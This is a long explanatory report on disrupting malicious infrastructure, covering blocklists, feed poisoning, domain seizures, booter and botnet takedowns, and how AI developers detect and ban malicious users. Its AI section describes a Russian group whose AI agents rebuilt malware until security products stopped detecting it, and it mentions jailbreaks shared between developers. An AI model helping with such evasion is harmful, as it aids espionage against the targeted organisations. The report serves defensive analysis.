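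The streamers often seem to have moved to new addresses. Of 6,630 blocked domains for which the researchers had DNS history, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. Some of these moves may have been routine, and a new address doesn't help if the viewer's resolver still blocks the domain. Sommese and colleagues conclude that Italy should stop blocking by address and block domains only as a last resort, for the length of a match. That seems right for football, since a stream is worth little after the match. A botnet's control server may need a longer block, but the block should still have an end date.

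### Feed poisoning

The false positives described so far were accidents or careless reports. In feed poisoning, an attacker deliberately gets a harmless target onto a blocklist so that defenders' own systems cut it off. Someone could report the real payroll service to a public feed as a phishing site, perhaps with a convincing fake screenshot. If hundreds of companies blocked it automatically on payday, their staff might not get paid. An attacker can also make traffic appear to come from the target's address, or write malware that contacts a legitimate site, hoping that automated analysis will add that site to a blocklist.

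The risk is greater when one list controls what a whole country can reach. Sommese and colleagues warn that a hostile actor with access to Piracy Shield could request a block on critical national infrastructure. They report no such attempt, but the Google Drive incident showed that one mistaken request could disrupt a major service.

Confidence scores limit the harm one doubtful report can do. STIX lets the furniture maker's analyst attach a score from 0 to 100 to her indicator. A company might log matches with a score above 30, warn users above 60, and block automatically only above 90. An anonymous report about the payroll service would then get an analyst's attention without stopping anyone's wages. But different providers may use the same score for very different levels of certainty.

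Expiry dates limit how long the harm lasts. In STIX, an indicator can include a time after which recipients should stop treating it as valid. Spamhaus provides a script that marks each text copy of DROP as expiring 26 hours after its timestamp, so a company that stops receiving updates can tell its copy is out of date. If the false report about the payroll service expired after a day, the attacker would have to submit it again and risk attracting attention. Expiry also unblocks addresses that have a new owner, as in many of the Italian cases. However, an attacker can wait for a short block to end.

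An allowlist names domains and addresses that the system must never block automatically. It should include the company's bank, its payroll service and the major cloud platforms. Criminals also host malicious files on those platforms, so the company still needs another way to block those files, such as by their full web addresses. Sommese and colleagues point out that even the people who run a critical service may not know everything it depends on. Allowlisting a hospital's website doesn't help if somebody blocks the company that handles its DNS.

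Another defence is to block only what several independent sources list. Suppose the company in the earlier example has two lists that each catch 80 percent of malicious connections and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, blocking only connections flagged by both lists would stop 64 malicious connections and about one harmless one. About 98 percent of the blocks would be correct, but the company would miss 16 more malicious connections than it would using either list alone.

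Real lists agree much less often than that. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free domain blocklists with a week of real DNS traffic from a research and education network. About 3,140 names in the traffic were on at least one list, but only 30 were on two, and none were on all three. A rule requiring two lists to agree would have blocked less than 1 percent of these names. Some of the other 99 percent were probably harmless, but a company that used the rule for everything would give up most of its protection. It makes more sense to require agreement only when a mistake would seriously disrupt work, such as before blocking a domain that hundreds of employees use.

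The lists may not be independent, either. If three feeds copy the same false report about the payroll service, a company that subscribes to all three will seem to have three confirmations. To spot this, the company needs to know where each entry originated and what evidence supports it. Plonka and colleagues found that this information was largely missing from both the free lists and commercial products.

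## Which legal powers take an actor off the network, and how long does it last?

Removing payroll-verify.example for everyone requires persuading or compelling its domain registrar or hosting company to act. Many of these companies will act on a well-documented complaint, because fraud breaks their terms of service. Legal powers matter most when a company refuses, when hundreds of domains have to be removed at the same time, or when the malware is already on victims' computers.

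### Seizing domains and suing for them

In a US domain seizure, investigators get a warrant from a judge and serve it on the registry, the company that keeps the master list of names for an ending such as .com. The registry then points the domain at a server the government controls. Attackers are most vulnerable if they wrote the domain into their software, because installed copies can't easily switch to another. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Justice Department used this weakness against QScan and QTRouter, two parts of a Chinese espionage system. Uren doubts that Beijing will give up such networks, because they are too useful.

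A private company can't get a warrant, but it can sue for a court order. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit brings cases against unnamed defendants, arguing that botnet operators harm Microsoft's customers and misuse its trademarks. A judge can grant the order before the defendants hear about it, since a warning would give them time to move. In 2011 Microsoft used such an order to have the control servers of Rustock, a huge spam botnet, removed from several US hosting companies, and the botnet never recovered.

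One-sided hearings make mistakes more likely because nobody in court speaks for the other people affected. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's 2013 action against the Citadel botnet drew criticism for its effect on innocent third parties. Roman Hüssy of abuse.ch estimated that about 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 domains Microsoft took were already sinkholes that researchers were running to find and warn victims.

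### Cleaning victims' computers remotely

PlugX is malware that gives an intruder control of a Windows computer. Hackers paid by the Chinese government used one version of it on thousands of computers, mostly without the owners' knowledge. Sekoia.io, a French security company, found a command that makes this version delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't affect anything else on the computer or collect the computer's contents, then obtained nine warrants, one after another, between August 2024 and January 2025. It probably needed so many because investigators generally have to carry out a US search warrant within 14 days. According to the Justice Department, the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

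The FBI told the owners afterwards, through their internet providers, without asking them first. Asking thousands of people it knew only by IP address would have been impractical, and a judge did review the plan. But a faulty command could have damaged thousands of computers at once, so the testing was essential.

Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* quotes an account that at least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the PlugX control server since September 2023. That is more than ten times the number of machines the FBI cleaned, but one laptop can use many addresses, so the number of machines it missed is probably far smaller than the gap between the two figures. This version of PlugX also spreads on USB drives, which could reinfect a cleaned computer.

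The FBI seems likely to do more of this. Its first unclassified cyber strategy, published in September 2026, includes a programme for court-authorised remote surveillance and disruption when ordinary techniques aren't enough, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026).

### Arrests and sanctions

An arrest removes the person who would otherwise rebuild the botnet. Defenders broke up Kelihos, another spam botnet, in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and each time a new version appeared. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Peter Levashov, who was on holiday in Barcelona, while the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike cut off his control of the infected machines. Kelihos has not returned. But Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so police might never have caught Levashov if he had stayed there.

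"Bulletproof" hosting companies attract criminals by ignoring complaints. If such a company is in a country that won't act against it, the US Treasury can sanction it, which freezes its US assets and bars Americans from doing business with it. In July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host it accused of serving ransomware gangs and the operators of password-stealing software.

Sanctions put pressure on a host's suppliers, such as banks and the networks that carry its traffic, but don't disconnect its servers directly. After the Treasury sanctioned Aeza, the host moved its addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore as a front that November, four months after it sanctioned Aeza. Registering a new company takes far less time than that, so a host willing to keep changing its name can keep operating under names that aren't yet sanctioned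 for a long time.

### Who may hack back?

The furniture maker can block the attacker's server but can't legally break into it, even to delete its own stolen passwords. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, with some exceptions for law enforcement, and most other countries have similar laws. Critics of the ban argue that companies own most of the internet's infrastructure and shouldn't have to rely on defence alone. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes this debate. A strong reason for the ban is that attackers often work through machines they have hacked, so the furniture maker might damage a hospital's computer if it retaliated against the address in its logs.

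On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that would let selected companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The memorandum doesn't change the anti-hacking law (KMUW, *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, 2026), so a company that hacks on its own still breaks that law.

Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a bank could pass evidence about a criminal group to a participating company, which could then propose an operation. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security would have to review the proposal and approve it in writing. The company could then spy on or destroy the group's systems under government supervision. The departments can require the company to put up at least $1 million, which it would lose if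 it broke its contract. The two officials can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or would amount to an armed attack under international law.

Two of the rules leave a lot of room for mistakes. The first tells officials to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence connects them. This speeds up approval, but criminal groups and intelligence services sometimes share people and tools, and a state might respond very differently from a gang. The second requires a company to stop if its operation goes beyond what officials approved, but the memorandum's examples all involve American people and systems. If an operation affected a hacked server at a Dutch hospital, the hospital would have to rely on a general promise to respect international obligations.

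The memorandum gave officials 60 days to write the operating procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a few days after that deadline, the administration was still trying to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them legally. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) had warned in August that the missing details would "make or break the effort". Arthur Tellis, a former Defense Department staffer, told KMUW that companies would probably be better at surveillance than at disruption.

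Some in Congress want to go further and authorize private-sector hacking. In July, a Senate committee approved a pilot, according to *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026). Senator Mike Lee has introduced a bill to let the president license "cyber privateers", who could keep a share of what they took from foreign criminals, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. That share would give privateers a reason to choose the richest targets over the most harmful ones.

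Japan has given similar powers to officials, but companies still may not hack back. Parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025, which takes full effect by 2027. It allows the police and, for the most serious foreign attacks, the Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable an attacker's servers, including those abroad. An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance. The law also lets the government analyse technical data from internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders to find those servers before an attack does much damage.

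### A global takedown of DDoS-for-hire sites

Police usually announce how much they removed. Interpol's Operation Synergia III took down more than 45,000 malicious addresses and servers and led to 94 arrests, according to Computer Weekly's *Interpol obliterates cyber criminal infrastructure* (2026). Those totals don't measure how quickly the criminals replaced what they lost. Some of the best evidence on the speed of replacement comes from services that sell DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working.

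Sites known as booters sell DDoS attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. One of them, IPStresser, had more than two million registered users, according to prosecutors quoted by Krebs on Security. Police arrested seven people in the United States and Britain, and on 5 May 2023 the FBI seized another 13 domains. British police also set up fake booters and warned people who registered that DDoS attacks are illegal.

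*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened after the seizures. Some of the researchers had helped police identify the largest booters, and the seized domains led to a page the team hosted, so they could count visitors. They also collected four sets of attack records covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from networks of honeypots that imitate the misconfigured servers booters use to amplify their traffic, one from customers of NETSCOUT, a company that defends against DDoS attacks, and one from the totals that booters publish on their own websites. For each set, the team modelled weekly attacks, allowing for the long-term trend and the time of year, then tested whether attacks fell below the expected level after each wave of seizures.

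They did after the first wave. In the table, the NETSCOUT row covers only attacks using UDP, the type most associated with booters.

| Source of the records | Weekly attacks before and after | Drop estimated by the model | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3–62% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13–63% |
| NETSCOUT | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4–26% |
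| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5–20% |

The last two columns come from the model's coefficients. For Hopscotch the coefficient is −0.499, which corresponds to a drop of

`1 − e^(−0.499) ≈ 39%`

Vu and colleagues summarise the overall fall in attacks as 20 to 40 percent. Attacks almost certainly fell, but the ranges are too wide to be sure by how much. Attacks also fell significantly around Christmas 2021 in two of the four sets, without any takedown, so the researchers treat their result as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

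The effect lasted six weeks at most. Attacks then returned to their earlier level, and exceeded it in some of the data. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four data sets.

Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, mostly under nearly the same name and half of them within 19 hours. After the second wave, all 11 seized booters returned. Their operators seem to have prepared for the seizures, since the median time between registering a new domain and reopening fell from eight hours to two. They also relied less on US companies, which had registered 88 percent of the domains seized in the first wave and 69 percent of those seized in the second.

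The reopened sites got 80 to 90 percent less traffic than before, yet the number of attacks recovered, apparently because customers had moved to other services. A quarter of the visitors to seized domains tried more than one of them, so many already knew of other services. Most of the recovery came from small new services, while the two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all reported attacks, survived both waves.

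The pattern was similar after the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* that one was back among the million most popular websites three days later. Its operator had registered the new domain six months before the seizure, and the researchers' old login still worked. Police are still seizing booters, including 53 domains in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

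### Emotet and Lumma

The Emotet botnet delivered other criminals' malware, often by replying to email conversations it had stolen. In January 2021, police from eight countries carried out an operation against its servers, and Ukraine arrested two people. Police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected machines a version that contacted only police servers and deleted itself that April. Few takedowns have been so thorough, but in November 2021 researchers saw TrickBot, a separate botnet, installing a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled. Emotet's developers still had their code and their criminal partners, so they could rebuild without the machines they had lost.

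Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords from victims' computers, recovered much faster. In May 2025 Microsoft used a civil suit to take or block about 2,300 of its domains, and the Justice Department seized the websites where Lumma's customers managed their attacks. Nobody announced an arrest. The security company Trend Micro found that by July the number of people targeted was close to its usual level, and the operators had moved much of their infrastructure to a Russian host.

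That autumn, unknown people, possibly competitors, published what they said were the names and personal details of Lumma's core members. Lumma's activity dropped for a time as customers moved to rival programs such as StealC. Police targeted StealC and two other malware services in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*), and targeted StealC again in November (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The second operation may have been a planned follow-up, but the first clearly had not eliminated StealC.

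### Conficker and Sality

In 2009, defenders mostly contained the Conficker worm without removing it. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of security companies, researchers and domain registries, organised the effort to stop the worm's creators from getting control of its daily domain names. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to each other, and in April 2009 the creators used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them. But they never seem to have regained control of the whole botnet.

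The Working Group later considered this its greatest success, though it also judged that its greatest failure was not getting infected machines cleaned. Millions were still infected years later, according to research cited by Vu and colleagues, so somebody had to keep control of the domains all that time.

In 2026 defenders isolated another old botnet, Sality, which dates from 2003. Its infected machines passed commands to each other, peer to peer, so there was no central server to seize. Europol had supported efforts to remove parts of its infrastructure since 2017, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), but the botnet kept running. Sality attached itself to ordinary program files and spread through shared folders and USB drives, so it kept infecting new machines without its operator's help.

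CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company and its partners disrupted the Sality botnet on 31 August. Each infected machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they still responded. It never checked who they were, so CrowdStrike's machines could join the network. They replaced the real entries in the lists with sinkholes, starting with the publicly reachable machines that relayed commands to the rest. Most infected machines were behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to make contact. The operator couldn't fix the flaw with an update, because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Authorities in four countries also acted against domains linked to Sality, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026).

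CrowdStrike put the number of infected machines at more than 15,000. Europol's figure of one million was the botnet's historical peak, as CircleID pointed out. The machines are isolated, but malware already installed on them still works. For years this has mainly been a program that replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with the operator's, so victims can lose money until they remove it. Police had sent a removal program through Emotet's network, but they probably couldn't do the same with Sality because it accepted only software signed with its operator's secret key. The Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers and national response teams to warn victims.

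CrowdStrike describes the isolation as permanent, but only three months have passed. Neither the company nor the Justice Department announced an arrest, so the operator may be free to build something new.

### Comparing what lasted

Sality is too recent to include in the comparison.

| Takedown | How the operators kept control | Arrests | Machines cleaned remotely | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
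| Conficker, 2009 | Generated domains and peer-to-peer | None at the time | No | Contained, but infections lasted for years |
| Rustock, 2011 | Central servers | None | No | Did not return |
| Kelihos, 2011–2013 | Peer-to-peer | None | No | Returned each time |
| Kelihos, 2017 | Peer-to-peer | The operator | No | Did not return |
| Emotet, 2021 | Central servers | Two people | Yes | Returned in about ten months |
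| 48 booters, 2022 | Separate websites | Seven people | Not applicable | Attacks recovered in about six weeks |
| Lumma, 2025 | Central servers | None announced | No | Near its usual level in about two months |

Arresting the operator seems to have made the most difference. Kelihos is the closest to a fair test, since defenders disrupted the same man's botnet four times and only the attempt that included his arrest lasted. But the effect depends on who is arrested, and the two people arrested over Emotet evidently weren't essential to it. Vu and colleagues note that in a crowded market like DDoS-for-hire, arresting one seller may just help competitors.

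How a botnet was controlled had a less consistent effect. Central servers are easier to seize, but easier to replace if the operators keep backups and know their customers. An operator who loses a peer-to-peer network loses contact with all the infected machines at once. This may be why GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking passwords, never regained its former size after a 2014 takedown, although its alleged operator is still free in Russia. But Kelihos was also peer-to-peer and came back three times, while Rustock never came back despite having central servers. These cases are too few to separate the effect of a botnet's design from the effect of its operators' determination.

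Cleaning victims' machines protects the victims, but it didn't stop Emotet from returning. If machines stay infected, criminals can try to regain control of them. Many routers infected with the VPNFilter malware were still compromised two years after the FBI disrupted it in 2018, according to research that Vu and colleagues cite.

The same problem could affect a much larger operation. In March 2026, the Justice Department seized control infrastructure belonging to four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had infected at least 3 million devices, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). Many of the devices were cameras, video recorders and cheap television boxes, which owners rarely update. Canadian and German authorities targeted the suspected operators at the same time, but had announced no arrests when the article was published. Unless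 owners fix or replace the devices, another criminal could use the same weaknesses to take them over.

### The case for takedowns that don't last

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the booter study, argues that even brief disruption is worthwhile because it wastes operators' time, confuses customers and makes the market feel less safe. After the first wave, at least two booter operators openly gave up; one advertised his source code and another looked for freelance programming work. Messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. Forum users who had dismissed British police as incompetent began to worry about arrest.

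Damaged trust may matter even more to ransomware gangs, which depend on partners to carry out attacks and share the proceeds. LockBit was back online a week after police seized its servers in February 2024, but police had also taken over its website and used it to publish information about the gang and its partners. In May, Britain's National Crime Agency said the number of active partners had fallen from 194 to 69. The agency was assessing its own operation, but partners whose aliases police had published would have had good reason to leave.

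Timing also helps. Police often seize booters just before Christmas, when more people are playing online games. In the Hopscotch data, weekly attacks fell by about 20,000. If that drop had lasted the full six weeks, one honeypot network alone would have recorded about 120,000 fewer attacks. The takedown probably prevented fewer than that, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

Repeating the seizures might not keep attacks down permanently. Even if each wave worked for six weeks, police would need almost nine a year, and the second wave had no measurable effect. Between waves, operators also have time to prepare spare domains and move to companies outside the reach of US courts.

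Advertising cost much less and worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Earlier research cited by Vu and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Adverts suit booters because many of their customers are young and don't realise they are breaking the law. Fewer than 3 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy that would have hidden the visitor's address. Adverts are unlikely to dissuade the hackers behind PlugX, who work for a government.

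## How do AI developers cut off malicious users, and what do they tell each other?

An AI developer can close a malicious customer's account under its own terms of service, whereas the FBI needed a judge's approval to seize a booter's domain. The developer also tends to have better evidence than a hosting company, since it can usually read what the customer asked for. But a banned customer can return under another name or go to another developer, so a ban's effect depends partly on what developers tell each other.

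### From a suspicious request to a ban

If the payroll attacker had asked a chatbot to write the email, a polite reminder to staff to check their bank details before payday, the request might have looked like ordinary office work. It would have looked more suspicious if the same account had also asked for a copy of a payroll company's login page. Developers therefore have to examine whole accounts as well as single requests.

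Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company investigates misuse of its Claude models, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection often starts with a classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers for prohibited uses. Other leads come from enforcement staff, outside partners and published research.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research by a military institute that involved altering a mosquito-borne virus's ability to spread. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases since December 2025, investigators traced the request to a platform that gave covert access to US models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts,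 worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and told government authorities and the other affected AI developers. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

Attribution can be useful without naming anyone if it shows which accounts belong together. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team, probably Russian freelancers, that was building software for swarms of armed drones. Eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work, so a filter that judged each account separately would not have flagged them.

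The fifth step, strengthening, can still work after a banned user opens a new account, because a better classifier applies to everyone who uses the model. One researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's classifiers kept that work off its stronger models, and the company estimates that the weak models the researcher used gave mostly clerical help.

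Google does much the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, describes how Google disables malicious users' accounts and projects, then uses the findings to improve its classifiers and Gemini, its main AI model. Google's analysts also track hacking groups across the internet, so they can sometimes connect a prompt with an attack. For example, they saw an unidentified group use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, then target all of those accounts shortly afterwards in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

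OpenAI also bans accounts and publishes case studies, but it often has to rely on what the users typed. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also from February, describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scammers reporting to their bosses have reason to exaggerate. Anthropic has a similar problem with propaganda campaigns, which it may see while the organisers are still writing the material but cannot follow once they publish.

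Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had already investigated the radio station involved.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Case studies show what is possible, but not how common it is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the then-current version.

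Most of the banned users studied were preparing attacks. About 67 percent used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. These percentages don't describe all of Anthropic's bans, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Security teams often multiply such factors, but then a zero for any one makes the whole score zero, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victims would appear to pose no risk. Their score indicates how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

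The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this. The choice of accounts could also have contributed, if investigators collected more detail on dangerous users in the second half. But the change in techniques fits a real increase in risk, since more users asked for help inside networks they had already entered.

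The number of techniques a user employed was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic had disrupted in 2025 used 30, no more than some low-risk users, yet its risk score was 100. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

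ATT&CK had no entry for that kind of automation at the time. Anthropic said in June that it was talking to MITRE about how the catalogue might cover it. The study gives other defenders no accounts or addresses to block, because the researchers anonymised the data. It helps them by showing which methods to watch for.

### GTG-20006 and the shrinking life of an indicator

Anthropic labels attackers it has seen misusing AI as GTGs, short for Generative Threat Groups. It describes GTG-20006 as a Russian espionage operation. It considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government connects to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports that the Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters.

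The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It used AI agents to register domains, send phishing emails and sort stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. If a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection, then prepared the new version for use. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

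Attackers have always rebuilt malware after defenders detected it, but the work took time and skilled programmers. Suppose security products take D days to recognise a new version, and the group then takes R days to replace it. The products recognise the version in use for this share of the time:

`R / (D + R)`

If detection takes 10 days and programmers need 20 days to rebuild the malware, the products recognise it 67 percent of the time. If agents can rebuild it in one day, the share falls to 9 percent. Halving the detection time to five days would raise the share only to 17 percent. These numbers are invented, because Anthropic doesn't report how quickly GTG-20006 rebuilt its tools or how many victims it reached as a result. It says only that capable attackers can now outrun new detections "at least in theory".

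A shared file hash would still help an organisation find out whether the group had already broken in, but it would do much less to stop the next break-in. The group also designed some of its malware to freeze security updates on infected computers, so a new detection rule might never reach them. Domains are no more reliable as indicators if agents can register replacements.

This strengthens Bianco's case for detecting attackers' methods. GTG-20006 registered its own devices in victims' cloud accounts to keep its access, and an alert for unexpected new devices would work whatever the malware's hash was. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi and changed their DNS settings to send guests' traffic to its own servers. Microsoft published a report on that method in July, two months before Anthropic's. A hotel company could use Microsoft's report to look for unauthorised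 DNS changes without a sample of the malware.

AI could eventually make methods easy to replace too. But people were still refining the agents' instructions, which suggests that the group's methods changed more slowly than its files.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

GTG-20006 could have tried to run the same workflows on another company's model, so a warning to other developers would have been useful. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cyber cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but does not say what it shared about GTG-20006.

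The main formal channel between developers is an information-sharing agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members. Taking part is voluntary, and the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* emphasises large risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

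Members can share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, defined as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them; and worrying capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

The definition of a threat fits a Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020, which attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group said it wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but it failed. The definition fits the Cambodian romance scammers much less well, because they wanted a model to write flirtatious messages and could get that from an ordinary account.

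Recipients may use the information for nine safety and security purposes, including building profiles of attackers, detecting misuse, improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. A member that learned about a weakness in a rival's model could check its own model for the same problem but couldn't use the information in a sales pitch.

The reported results are favourable but vague. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their systems safer. It also says the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful research in biology and cybersecurity. The May brief adds that sharing led to "concrete" improvements but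 doesn't describe any.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public statements made about the agreement in its first 14 months. None discloses how many warnings members sent, how quickly they arrived, or whether one member's warning led another to ban anyone. Auditors could see how heavily CISA's automated exchange depended on one private platform, but outsiders could not tell if one Forum member were supplying nearly all the warnings.

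Some secrecy is justified, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would mainly help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings and the typical delay without revealing what the warnings contain. The two-firm arithmetic suggests that six companies have good reason to share if they expect to deal with each other for years, though they may not be able to tell what the others are withholding.

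A bigger gap is that the agreement provides no obvious way to warn a company outside the Forum if a user moves from a member's model to that company's. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working to include them.

### Is distillation a safety problem or a commercial one?

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to share information about distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, but all three companies forbid rivals to distill theirs without permission. The full story, which Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, said that OpenAI had confirmed taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. The Forum's May 2026 brief didn't mention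 distillation.

Anthropic has since said that seven Chinese companies distilled Claude on a large scale, usually through fraudulent accounts. It published totals for five of them, but the totals cover different periods in 2026, so the daily averages below are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
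| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

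The developers have money at stake. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in competition with the American companies' paid services. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft, and says it typically poses no risk to average users.

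Distillation is a safety concern because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it published no figures for this in the September report. If the finding is right, distillation also weakens future bans, because no developer can cut off someone who runs a copied model on their own computer.

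How much the copying matters is uncertain. As of April, the three American companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depended on it. Anthropic later said that Alibaba had used Claude's outputs to help train three versions of its Qwen model, but didn't say how much this improved them. Helen Toner, who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese companies could keep up (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She called distillation a breach of contract and warned that some countermeasures could wrongly flag legitimate customers.

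AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* makes the broader objection that AI companies cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. It is mostly about shared testing standards, which can affect when a rival releases a model. Distillation is an even clearer case, because the companies sharing warnings would benefit directly if the people they were warning about lost access.

Toner's answer was to favour measures that also help against other kinds of misuse, such as sharing threat intelligence. Whether a measure has these wider benefits seems a good test of whether the cooperation serves safety. The fake dating apps that Anthropic found in April used Claude through Chinese resellers, and resellers also served virologists and companies engaged in distillation. Sharing information about those resellers would help a developer stop all three, whereas sharing details of how a rival copied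 a model's reasoning would mostly protect a product.

People familiar with information sharing between AI developers told Bloomberg that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited it. However, current and former US officials have since doubted that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

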